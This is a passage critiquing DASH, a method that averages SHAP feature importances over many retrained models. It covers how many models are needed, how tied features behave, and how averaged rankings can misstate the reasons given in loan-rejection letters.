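The proposed remedy is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains about 25 models independently and averages each feature's importance over them. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 19 percent to 4 percent. The full method also varies the training settings and selects models that differ from one another, but Caraker and colleagues found that changing only the random seed worked about as well in their simulations. On the breast cancer data, the full method was somewhat more stable.

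How many models are needed depends on how different the features are. For a flip rate of at most 5 percent, the paper derives

number of models ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two measurements of cell size in the breast cancer data, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so it takes about 120 models. The flip rate for this pair was still 30 percent with 25 models. The paper reports that it fell to 0 with 50, but the researchers trained only 50 models in total. There is only one way to average all of them, so the rate probably had to be 0.

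If two features are interchangeable, Δ is 0 and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. Their averages move closer together as models are added, but which one is higher remains a matter of chance. The theorem that DASH produces an exact tie requires a balanced collection, which is impossible with two features and 25 models because 25 is odd. In practice, the ranking rarely changes because a further rule treats two features as tied if the difference between their averages is not statistically significant. This leaves some pairs unordered.

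Averaging also changes what the scores describe, from a single model to what the training procedure tends to produce from these data. Suppose a bank uses the model that returns x₁, and half of the retrained models return x₁ while the other half return x₂. The average importance is then 1/4 for each feature, although the bank's model ignores x₂. *The Attribution Impossibility* acknowledges this, and for debugging a deployed model it recommends using that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

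It nevertheless recommends the averaged ranking for letters to rejected loan applicants. In its example, income and debt-to-income ratio are tied, and the letter names them "jointly" as the main risk factors. If the bank's model used only income, the letter would be wrong to name debt-to-income ratio as a reason for the rejection.

The bank could avoid this mismatch by basing its decisions on the average output of all 25 models. Averaging the 25 models' signed marginal SHAP values for an applicant would then give exactly the SHAP values of the combined model that made the decision, as it does with the trees of a random forest.
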